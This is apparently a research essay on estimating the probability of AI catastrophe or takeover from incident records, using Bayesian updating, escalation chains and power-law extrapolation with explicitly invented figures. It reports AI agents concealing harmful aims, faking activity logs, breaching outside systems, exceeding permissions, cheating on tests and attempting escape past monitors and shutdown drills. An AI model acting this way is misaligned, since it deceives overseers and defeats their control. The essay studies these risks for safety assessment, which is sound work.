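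A clean record would still be evidence that a model's aims are acceptable. Suppose an analyst gives a new model a 60% chance of having acceptable aims, a 30% chance of having harmful aims that it pursues openly, and a 10% chance of having harmful aims that it conceals. Suppose also that the model has a 90% chance of getting through a year without a serious incident if its aims are acceptable or concealed, and a 5% chance if it pursues harmful aims openly. After a clean year, the probabilities become about 84%, 2% and 14%. The chance of harmful aims has fallen from 40% to 16%, but the chance of concealed harmful aims has risen from 10% to 14%. An analyst who thinks that only concealed aims could lead to catastrophe should therefore be slightly more worried after the clean year than before it.

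The best reply is that a system is unlikely to learn to deceive perfectly all at once. Less capable systems will probably try to hide things and fail, and those failures would enter the record. In one early example, the OpenAI agents faked parts of their activity logs before the investigators noticed. Mythos 5 wrote out its reasoning about the attack in text that the researchers could read. An analyst could count failed attempts at concealment separately, as near misses for a system that successfully conceals its aims.

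How useful that count would be depends on how long the clumsy stage lasts. If capabilities grow as fast as METR's recent measurements suggest, it could be over in a few model releases. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but acknowledges that those capabilities could be stronger than the company believes and that relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. A sudden change would leave few failed attempts to count.

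### Abilities that no deployed system has

A second objection applies even if no system ever hides anything. A permanent takeover might require an AI system to keep computers and power stations running without human help, or to defeat armed forces trying to stop it. If no deployed system can do these things, today's incidents differ in kind from a takeover. A false alarm can lead to catastrophe when armed missiles are ready to launch, but an agent that steals the answers to a test has no comparable means of causing one.

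This is a strong objection to using an incident count as a rate of catastrophe, but a weaker one to the common cause hypothesis, because a tendency can exist before the ability that would make it catastrophic. For example, measuring how often an agent exceeds its permissions could help predict what a more powerful agent would do with wider access. The analyst would also have to estimate when the missing abilities will arrive, and could not do that from incident records.

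According to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano sees a one in three chance that a superintelligence capable of overthrowing the government could exist within a year if nobody slows development. He based this estimate on arguments rather than incidents, though someone who finds it plausible has more reason to worry about this year's incidents.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) took models' limited capabilities into account, and METR still relied on this protection a year later, after models had become far more capable. By METR's assessment, anyone who predicted in 2025 that the protection would disappear within a year was wrong. But we can infer little from how long it has lasted about how much longer it will last.

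### Faults that developers can see

Developers have strong reasons to fix a fault once it embarrasses them. OpenAI withdrew the flattering update within days, and AISI no longer gives models internet access by default in its hacking tests. If companies keep learning from small failures, estimates of future risk based on past incidents will be too high. Aviation became much safer partly because airlines treated accidents as faults to correct, and an analyst in the 1970s who assumed that crash rates would stay the same would have greatly overestimated the number of deaths since then.

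Unlike an aircraft part, an AI model may behave differently when it is being tested. Training a model on its known failures might teach it to avoid harming people in general, or only in situations that resemble the tests. The measured failure rate would fall in either case. Fixing faults could also leave behind the ones that are hardest to detect, so the record would gradually become less useful even though it looked more reassuring.

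According to Patel, Christiano thinks that removing opportunities to cheat and building better graders will help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control. A developer could test part of this claim by leaving some kinds of failure out of training and checking whether they disappear too. If a model trained on hacking incidents also stopped cheating in accounting or research, that would suggest the training had changed the underlying tendency, provided the model had not recognised the checks as tests.

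### Whether the Hugging Face breach was a one-off

The same disagreements arise over July's breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Mills reports that some people at OpenAI regard it as a one-off. They expect later incidents to be less severe because the company has improved its controls and because it had been testing an unreleased model in unusual conditions. Security researchers agree that simple fixes would prevent some of what made the episode look dangerous. But other AI executives and safety researchers doubt that companies can prevent all such behaviour, since capable agents look for unanticipated ways around obstacles.

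Published within a week of OpenAI's disclosure, CNAS's *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026) predicted that the breach would not be the last of its kind and that failures of more capable models would have far greater consequences. Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, present the breach as part of a series that began when agents got loose inside OpenAI in May. They were marking the anniversary of a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone, so they already had a strong view of where the series was heading.

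"One-off" is already hard to defend as a description of events. AISI's incident also happened in July, Anthropic found four others in its own records, and Järviniemi and colleagues cite incidents involving Meta's and Google's models. Mills reports that by late September OpenAI had also disclosed that its agents had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users, and mentions a breach of an Australian government website.

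People who call the breach a one-off could still be right about its cause. Anthropic's four incidents and AISI's all happened during hacking tests, in which the models had instructions to attack something, fewer safeguards than usual and internet access. If those conditions were the main cause, isolating the tests better should prevent more incidents like these. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gives this view some support, because the company also searched its transcripts of many other kinds of work and found nothing else as serious.

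But better isolation would reduce the number of breaches under either explanation, so a year with few breaches would not settle the dispute. The number of attempts would be more informative. If agents in sealed tests keep trying to reach outsiders as often as before, the companies will have contained the tendency without removing it. If agents begin to make similar attempts in ordinary work, where nobody has asked them to attack anything, it will be much harder to attribute the behavior to the tests.

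## Calculating a catastrophe probability from incident records

Even if OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face had the same cause as a future AI takeover would, an analyst would still need a way to turn a count of such breaches into a probability. One method is to multiply the number of incidents by the chance that an incident escalates. Another is to extend the pattern from small incidents to much larger ones. A third is to start with an estimate based on arguments and revise it after each incident. The calculations below illustrate these methods with invented figures, so their results are not estimates of the actual risk.

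### Multiplying incidents by the chance of escalation

Suppose *n* near misses for catastrophe happen in *T* years and none of them escalates. The yearly rate of near misses is *n*/*T*. For the escalation probability, the formula that Barrett and colleagues applied to steps nobody had observed gives an average of 1/(*n* + 2). The expected number of catastrophes a year is then

*n*/*T* × 1/(*n* + 2) ≈ 1/*T*

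With one year of records, 100 near misses give an estimate of 0.98 catastrophes a year, and 10,000 give 0.9998. With four years of records, roughly the time since ChatGPT's launch, both counts give about 0.25. The estimate would also be the same whether the analyst defined a catastrophe as 1,000 deaths or a billion, as long as neither had happened.

The count cancels because the calculation's only fact about catastrophes is that *T* years passed without one. Dividing those years into more incidents adds no information about how easily an incident escalates. Correcting for unrecorded incidents makes no difference either. If the database held only 1% of near misses, the true number would be 100 times as high, but the average escalation probability would be about a hundredth as high.

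Counting intermediate stages doesn't solve the problem. Suppose that in one year agents cause 10,000 incidents, get out of a sandbox in 500 of them and reach another company's systems in ten, and that no catastrophe follows. Multiplying the stages gives

10,000 × 500/10,000 × 10/500 × 1/12 ≈ 0.83

The 10,000 and the 500 both cancel, so only the ten most serious incidents affect the result. With 1,000 of those instead of ten, the result would have risen only to 0.998.

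Steps that no incident has reached affect the estimate only through the starting assumption, because the formula assigns a probability of one-half to a step with no cases. Adding one such step to the path therefore halves the estimate, and adding ten divides it by about 1,000. The incident record doesn't limit how many such steps an analyst may add.

### Choosing a different starting point

A prior is a probability distribution that expresses what an analyst believes before seeing the data. Barrett and colleagues' formula starts by giving equal weight to every escalation probability. For AI incidents this is an extreme prior, because it implies a one-half chance that the first incident ends in catastrophe. An analyst might instead start with an average escalation probability of one in 10,000, using the distribution Beta(1, 9,999). This is equivalent to starting with equal weights and adding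 9,998 imaginary harmless incidents. After *n* real harmless incidents, the average escalation probability is 1/(10,000 + *n*).

The table gives the expected number of catastrophes a year under three priors, each with one year of records and no catastrophe.

| Incidents in the year | Equal weights | Average of 1 in 10,000 | Average of 1 in 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
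| 10,000 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.01 |

The count now affects the estimate, but only because the analyst started with a firm opinion. A hundred harmless incidents lower the average escalation probability only from one in 10,000 to one in 10,100, so the analyst has in effect multiplied the count by a number chosen in advance. When there are enough incidents to outweigh that opinion, the count cancels out again. A million incidents with the middle prior would give 0.99 catastrophes a year.

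Engineers face a similar problem with equipment that has never failed. *Probabilistic Frequency Hazard Analysis* (2026) estimates how often power stations and cables suddenly disconnect from an electricity grid. One cable had failed 53 times, so its estimated rate came largely from its own record. For wind farms with no recorded failures, the estimate came mostly from a prior for that type of technology, which is reasonable because there are other wind farms to compare them with. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that AI catastrophe has no such reference class, a group of similar past cases from which to take a rate.

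An analyst can avoid claiming a more detailed belief than they have. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) allows partial statements, such as 90% confidence that an unsafe state leads to catastrophe less than once in 1,000 times, and calculates cautiously from those alone. The 90% and the one in 1,000 still come from judgement. The paper also points out that engineers normally redesign a robot after a catastrophic failure, which makes the old failure data obsolete, so the usable record almost always consists of harmless cases.

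Because of this cancellation, if safety work had always halved a company's incidents, the calculation with equal weights would not give a lower probability of catastrophe. The cancellation was only partial in Barrett and colleagues' full model, and smaller still in the version where leaders never believe a false alarm in calm periods.

A fall in incidents from one year to the next can indicate a relative change in risk, even if the record can't establish the level of risk. If 10,000 incidents happen in the first year without a catastrophe, the average escalation probability is about one in 10,000. If the analyst expects only 5,000 incidents in the second year, the expected number of catastrophes for that year is about 0.5 instead of 1. But this comparison requires the recording and escalation probabilities to stay the same, and a new model could suddenly change the escalation probability.

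### Testing the barriers separately

The number of incidents cancels out only when it and the chance that an incident escalates are both estimated from the same record. Separate evidence about escalation would make the count useful again. Nuclear regulators already have such evidence, because their plant models rely on tests and failures of individual components, so finding more faults doesn't automatically lower the estimated chance that each one escalates.

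Statisticians have studied this approach for decades. In *The performance of precursor-based estimators for rare event frequencies*, Bier and Yi (1995) noted that near misses can help produce accurate estimates when accidents are too rare to count, and compared several estimation methods in simulations. *Precursor-based hierarchical Bayesian approach for rare event frequency estimation* (2013) demonstrated a related method on the Deepwater Horizon accident. The objection to the first calculation therefore doesn't apply to near-miss data in general.

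An example from self-driving cars shows how much testing components separately can lower the estimate. In *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), engineers re-enact a rare road hazard 1,000 times on a test track and count how often each of three sensor channels misses it. The channels miss it zero, one and two times. The formula with equal weights adds one to the failures and two to the tests, which gives failure probabilities of about 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.3%. If the channels fail independently, the chance that all three miss the hazard is about six in a billion. If we knew only that the three had never failed together in 1,000 runs, the same formula would give about one in 1,000.

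An AI company could run similar tests. Suppose it stages 1,000 escape attempts and its monitor misses two. In 100 drills, its staff fail to shut down an escaped model five times. The same formula gives failure probabilities of 0.3% and 5.9%, so about 18 in every 100,000 escape attempts would get past both the monitor and the staff. With ten real attempts a year, the expected number of models running beyond their developer's control is about 0.002 a year. With 1,000 attempts, it is about 0.2. The estimate now rises in proportion to the number of real attempts, but it still doesn't give the chance that an escaped model causes a catastrophe.

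Testing barriers one at a time can also make a system look too safe. *An application of copulas to accident precursor analysis* (1998) warns that a safety system generally has different failure probabilities in normal conditions and in an accident. A monitor that catches 998 of 1,000 staged escape attempts might do much worse against a model that has already disabled logging.

The nuclear industry's experience suggests how large the error can be. Sornette, Maillart and Kröger (2012), in *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems*, compared the results of such plant models with actual accidents. Even a pessimistic figure from the models, one core-damage event per 10,000 reactor-years, implied only about one such event in the history of nuclear power, but there had been three to five, depending on how one counts Fukushima. So few events can't prove much, so Sornette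 and colleagues also looked at financial losses and concluded that the models had underestimated the frequency of accidents costing more than $1 billion about a hundredfold.

*Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) reports the specialists' reply that the method is sound but that people often apply it only to normal operation and to faults that start inside the plant. Similarly, an AI company could carefully test its monitor and shutdown drills without accounting for an attack by a rival, a stolen password or a mistake by the outside firm that built the test.

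### Extending a pattern from small events to large ones

The second method doesn't require a list of barriers. For many kinds of event, including earthquakes and power cuts, researchers have found that frequency falls by a roughly constant factor each time size increases tenfold. This relationship is a power law:

number of events of size *x* or larger = *C* × *x*^(–*α*)

*C* is a constant that depends on how common the events are, and the exponent *α* describes how quickly events become rarer as they get larger. A small exponent means large events are relatively common, so the distribution has a heavy tail.

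Suppose a year's records contain 1,000 AI incidents that each cost at least $10,000, of which ten cost at least $10 million. The count falls 100-fold while the size rises 1,000-fold, so *α* is log 100 ÷ log 1,000, or 2/3. Take the threshold for catastrophe to be a loss of $1 trillion, which is five more powers of ten. The estimated rate is

10 × 10^(–5 × 2/3) ≈ 0.005 a year

or about once in 200 years. A trillion-dollar loss need not kill many people or end human control, but it's a threshold that a database of financial losses can at least express.

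Small losses are less likely to be recorded. Suppose the database recorded all ten large events but only 1% of the minor ones. Then there were actually about 100,000 minor events, and the count falls 10,000-fold over the same range of sizes. The exponent becomes 4/3. Including the 99,000 missing events therefore lowers the estimated rate of trillion-dollar losses by a factor of more than 2,000, to about 0.000002 a year, or once in nearly 500,000 years.

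The result also depends on how many of the large events went unrecorded.

| Share of minor events recorded | Share of large events recorded | Exponent | Trillion-dollar losses a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 2/3 | 0.005 |
| 1% | 100% | 4/3 | 0.000002 |
| 1% | 10% | 1 | 0.001 |
| 1% | 1% | 2/3 | 0.5 |

The same 1,000 entries are compatible with a catastrophe every two years or one every half a million years. These rates differ by a factor of more than 200,000, far beyond the 100-fold limit that Mengesha and colleagues set. In the last row, the database misses small and large events equally, so the exponent is unchanged, but the rate at every size is 100 times higher. An AI incident database could quite plausibly miss large events, since companies have strong reasons to keep their worst failures private.

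Even with a perfect record, the estimate would be very uncertain. For ten large events, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying average runs from about 4.8 to 18. Because that count affects both the exponent and the starting point, the estimated rate could range from about 0.0007 to 0.02 a year. Extrapolating over five powers of ten turns a fourfold uncertainty in the count into a more than 30-fold uncertainty in the rate.

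Researchers often deal with missing small events by ignoring everything below a cut-off, as Wheatley and colleagues did in their study of 174 nuclear accidents. The exponent fell when they included accidents that cost less than $20 million, which they expected because the record misses small events. Above the cut-off, the exponent was fairly stable. An analyst could do the same with AI incidents, but a cut-off high enough to remove the bias might leave only a few cases.

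### How well such extrapolations work

The most encouraging example comes from terrorism. In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, Clauset and Woodard (2012) estimated the probability of an attack as deadly as that of 11 September 2001, which killed nearly 3,000 people. They took a database of 13,274 deadly attacks from 1968 to 2007, removed the 2001 attack and fitted several curves to the larger ones that remained. A power law fitted attacks with at least ten deaths. They estimated an 11 to 35% chance of at least one attack on the scale of 2001 during those 40 years, so such an attack was not extremely unlikely.

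In a *Rejoinder* (2014) to comments on the paper, Clauset and Woodard argued that the smoothness of the pattern suggests that much smaller events can yield accurate estimates for large ones. They also found this smoothness puzzling, since individual attacks depend heavily on chance and local circumstances. If terrorism follows a regular pattern for reasons no one understands, AI incidents might too. But the 2001 attack was only about six times as deadly as the next largest, while the AI example above extrapolates by a factor of 100,000.

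Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, estimated how often a catastrophe would occur from records of smaller cyberattacks and outages that each hit many companies at once. They used a language model to find more than 150 such events in insurance claims from 2020 to 2024, and measured each by the number of insured victims. Events became about 5.5 times rarer with every tenfold increase in size. Extending that pattern, they expect an event 100 times as large as the biggest in their data about once every 206 years, at a cost of around $200 billion.

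The 206-year estimate is very uncertain. When Henderson and colleagues repeated the calculation on 10,000 random resamplings of their data, the results had a standard deviation of 621 years. Two other curves fitted the data at least as well as the power law. Both make extreme events rarer, so the researchers kept the power law as a worst case.

A historical check also cast doubt on the curve. The curve implies an event ten times as large as the biggest recent one every 28 years, but by one reading of a separate list of losses, there were nine such events in the 28 years to 2026. Henderson and colleagues point out that most losses on that list date from before 2005, and that the number of victims is only a rough guide to cost. These explanations are fair, but they also mean that the pattern has changed within a generation.

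Sornette and colleagues describe a simple model of nuclear accidents that gives one reason why a power law might appear. In the model, an accident breaks one barrier after another, each with the same probability, and each break multiplies the damage. If one accident in five gets through the next barrier and each break makes the damage ten times worse, the exponent is about 0.7, which is roughly what they found in a database of 99 real events.

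In that model, the pattern continues to larger sizes only while each new barrier is about as likely to fail as the last. Wheatley and colleagues found signs that this stops being true in the largest reactor accidents. The four largest releases of radiation, including those at Chernobyl and Fukushima, were well above what the pattern in smaller releases would predict. The researchers suggest that an accident may become uncontrollable beyond a certain point, and call such events "dragon-kings". The evidence is thin because it comes from only 15 releases, but an AI takeover might plausibly have a similar point of no return.

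Safety improvements can also change the pattern. Wheatley and colleagues found that the typical nuclear accident after 1980 cost about a quarter as much as before, but the most expensive ones became relatively more common. An earlier study by Sornette and colleagues, based on fewer accidents, found no significant change in the shape of the severity distribution, even though the rate of incidents fell by about 70% after Chernobyl. On either finding, having fewer accidents did not make the remaining ones less likely to become disasters.

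*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) reports signs of a similar shift in AI. Incidents per unit of use seem to be falling, while the largest loss that a single incident can cause seems to be rising. If so, an exponent fitted to chatbot mistakes from 2022 would be too high for agents in 2026. Perrier's more theoretical *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) describes conditions under which a system that suddenly crosses a threshold would produce heavy-tailed damage. This is a reason to expect a heavy tail, but it doesn't give a value for the exponent.

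Extrapolating from smaller events can also overstate the risk. *Can a war cause human extinction* argues that a power law fitted to all wars greatly overstates the chance of one that kills everybody, because the deadliest wars are rarer than the power law predicts. A rough check using figures from *Analyzing the historical rate of catastrophes* gives a similar result. Catastrophes that killed 0.1% of the population happened about 0.08 times a year, and those that killed 1% about 0.02 times, a fourfold drop. Another fourfold drop would put catastrophes that killed 10% at 0.005 a year, but the estimate from the larger events is 0.002, so the extrapolation would have overstated the risk by a factor of 2.5.

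At least one study has directly tested whether small errors by AI models predict serious ones. In *ERRORQUAKE*, Wang (2026) asked each of 21 language models 10,000 factual questions and graded every answer from 0 (correct) to 4 (a confident fabrication). Wang then used each model's errors on easy questions to predict how many errors graded 3 or higher it would make on hard ones. The prediction was too low by more than a factor of 1.5 for 17 models and within that factor for the other four. The method did better, though not well, at ranking the models by how many of these serious errors they would make.

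Wang traced the failure to the questions, because hard ones produced more errors of every grade than easy ones, although the ratio of small to serious errors was about the same. Records of everyday AI use may mislead an analyst in the same way, since agents will be given harder tasks and wider access in future. A pure power law was not the best fit for any model's errors. The test is limited, because it measured fabricated facts rather than disasters and its scale stops at 4, but it is still evidence against assuming that a pattern from routine use will hold under more demanding conditions.

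### Revising an argument-driven estimate

An incident can also serve as evidence about a hypothesis. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% probability to the hypothesis that current training methods will lead to an AI takeover, and AI agents then break into another company. The forecaster estimates the likelihood ratio, which is how much more likely the breach was if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.

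The calculation is easiest with odds. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. If the breach was twice as likely under the dangerous hypothesis, the odds become 2 to 9, or 18%. If it was three times as likely, they become 3 to 9, or 25%. If it was equally likely under both hypotheses, the estimate stays at 10%, even if the breach was alarming.

| Likelihood ratio | Starting from 1% | Starting from 10% |
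|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 2 | 2% | 18% |
| 3 | 2.9% | 25% |

This method avoids the cancellation because it takes the level of risk from an argument and uses the record only to adjust it. The drawback is that two forecasters who start far apart stay far apart. If one forecaster's estimate starts at ten times the other's, it is still more than eight times the other's after both update on a breach with a likelihood ratio of 3.

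The likelihood ratio depends on a judgement about what caused the incident. Someone at OpenAI who attributes the Hugging Face breach to the unusual test conditions would choose a ratio of about 1, while someone who attributes it to a general tendency might choose 3. For the agent that deleted Summer Yue's emails after losing her instruction, a ratio close to 1 seems right, because a memory fault could easily occur in a system with no dangerous tendency. Investigating an incident can therefore matter more than adding another to the database. For example, AISI's experiments on Claude Mythos 5 made an innocent misunderstanding harder to believe.

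Forecasters can check their consistency by asking what they would have concluded from a year without a serious breach. Suppose a breach had a 60% chance of happening this year under the dangerous hypothesis and a 30% chance otherwise. If a breach raises the probability of the dangerous hypothesis from 10% to 18%, a year without one must lower it to about 6%. Forecasters who raise their estimate after every breach but never lower it after a year without one are not using the evidence properly.

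Several incidents count separately only if they are independent. Five independent breaches, each with a ratio of 2, would multiply the odds by 32 and raise the estimate from 10% to 78%. If one badly configured test had caused all five, they would add little more evidence than one breach, and the estimate would stay near 18%. Anthropic's four incidents had a shared origin, so multiplying their ratios would greatly exaggerate the evidence.

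How people found the incident matters too. If a company searches hundreds of millions of transcripts, it may find something disturbing whether or not its models have a dangerous tendency. The calculation should then compare how likely the search was to find something this bad if the models have that tendency and if they don't. Journalists make a similar selection when they report the most alarming case of the month.

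An incident may also bear on only part of an argument. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* turns a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith into a probabilistic model, in which the final probability depends on several claims. In a simplified version, suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance that developers build a sufficiently powerful system, a 40% chance that it then seeks power nobody intended it to have, and a 50% chance that people fail to stop it. The product is 10%. If a breach is twice as likely when the second claim is true as when it is false, observing one raises that claim's probability from 40% to 57% and the product to 14%. Even certainty that the second claim is true would raise the product only to 25%.

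The breach might lower the estimated chance that people fail to stop a dangerous system, if it prompts companies to search their logs and isolate their tests better. The overall risk could then fall even while the evidence for a dangerous tendency grows.

Forecasters could make likelihood ratios less arbitrary by publishing them before anything happens. *Probability of AI-caused disaster* compares predictions from the forecasting platforms Manifold and Metaculus. One question sets a threshold of $1 billion in damage and counts each death as $10 million, so 100 deaths would meet it. These predictions come from judgement, not incident counts. But if forecasters also said how likely the event would be under each of two hypotheses, nobody could choose a convenient ratio after seeing the result.

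### Published attempts

Published estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe based on incident counts are hard to find. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) notes that most work on catastrophic AI risk is still qualitative, and that researchers disagree about the possible scenarios and the numbers to put into them.

An online guide, *Incident Database Integration*, comes closer than most sources to calculating a catastrophe probability. It starts with about 50 chatbot incidents in the AI Incident Database over two years and a rough guess that companies were running 10,000 chatbots. That gives 0.25 incidents per 100 chatbots a year. The guide then assumes that about 10% of incidents get reported, which raises the count from 50 to 500. The steps are sensible, but the 10,000 and the 10% are not measurements, and the result is a rate of ordinary chatbot incidents.

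The guide also estimates an average loss of $533,000 per incident, assuming that 60% of incidents are minor, 30% moderate and 10% major, with typical losses of $5,000, $100,000 and $5 million. This calculation treats the median loss in each group as the average. The guide's own loss distributions have long upper tails, and including them raises the average to about $870,000.

The choice of curve matters far more at the top of the scale. The guide uses lognormal curves, whose tails eventually fall off much faster than a power law's. Under them, fewer than one incident in 10^34 would cost $1 trillion, which makes such a loss effectively impossible. If losses above $5 million instead followed a power law with an exponent of 2/3, about one in 3,400 of them would reach $1 trillion. The guide doesn't calculate a probability of catastrophe, and any probability calculated from its curves would come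 from their lognormal shape.

*Dark Speculation* (2025) models catastrophic loss as the number of events combined with the size of each, and says an analyst must first specify the distribution of sizes. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) suggests borrowing that distribution from a similar system without AI. For a warehouse robot, an analyst could begin with data on conventional machines, then add a small probability of an extreme failure. Experts would choose that probability at first, and incidents could later correct it. This could work well in warehouses, where robots pick items all day and mistakes soon accumulate. For a catastrophe, however, the probability that experts would have to choose is the one the analyst is trying to estimate.

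Developers might do better by predicting rare behaviour from tests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) measures the probability that a model gives an undesired response to each of a set of test questions, and uses the highest probabilities to forecast how the model will behave when many more people use it. The method supplies the exposure data that incident databases lack. It assumes that the test questions resemble future ones, which Wang's results suggest is risky when tasks become harder. It forecasts only the model's behaviour, so an analyst would still need to estimate the chance that the behaviour leads to a catastrophe.

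Researchers can check whether an incident database reflects ordinary risk trends before using it to predict catastrophes. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* did this for self-driving cars, because California requires their operators to file reports. It used statistical methods to identify periods of rising and falling risk from the AI Incident Database alone, then compared them with the state's data. The agreement score was 0.062, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Experts who read the same data found changes that the statistical methods had missed. Researchers can't run the same check for agents that evade human control, because there is no complete public record to compare against.
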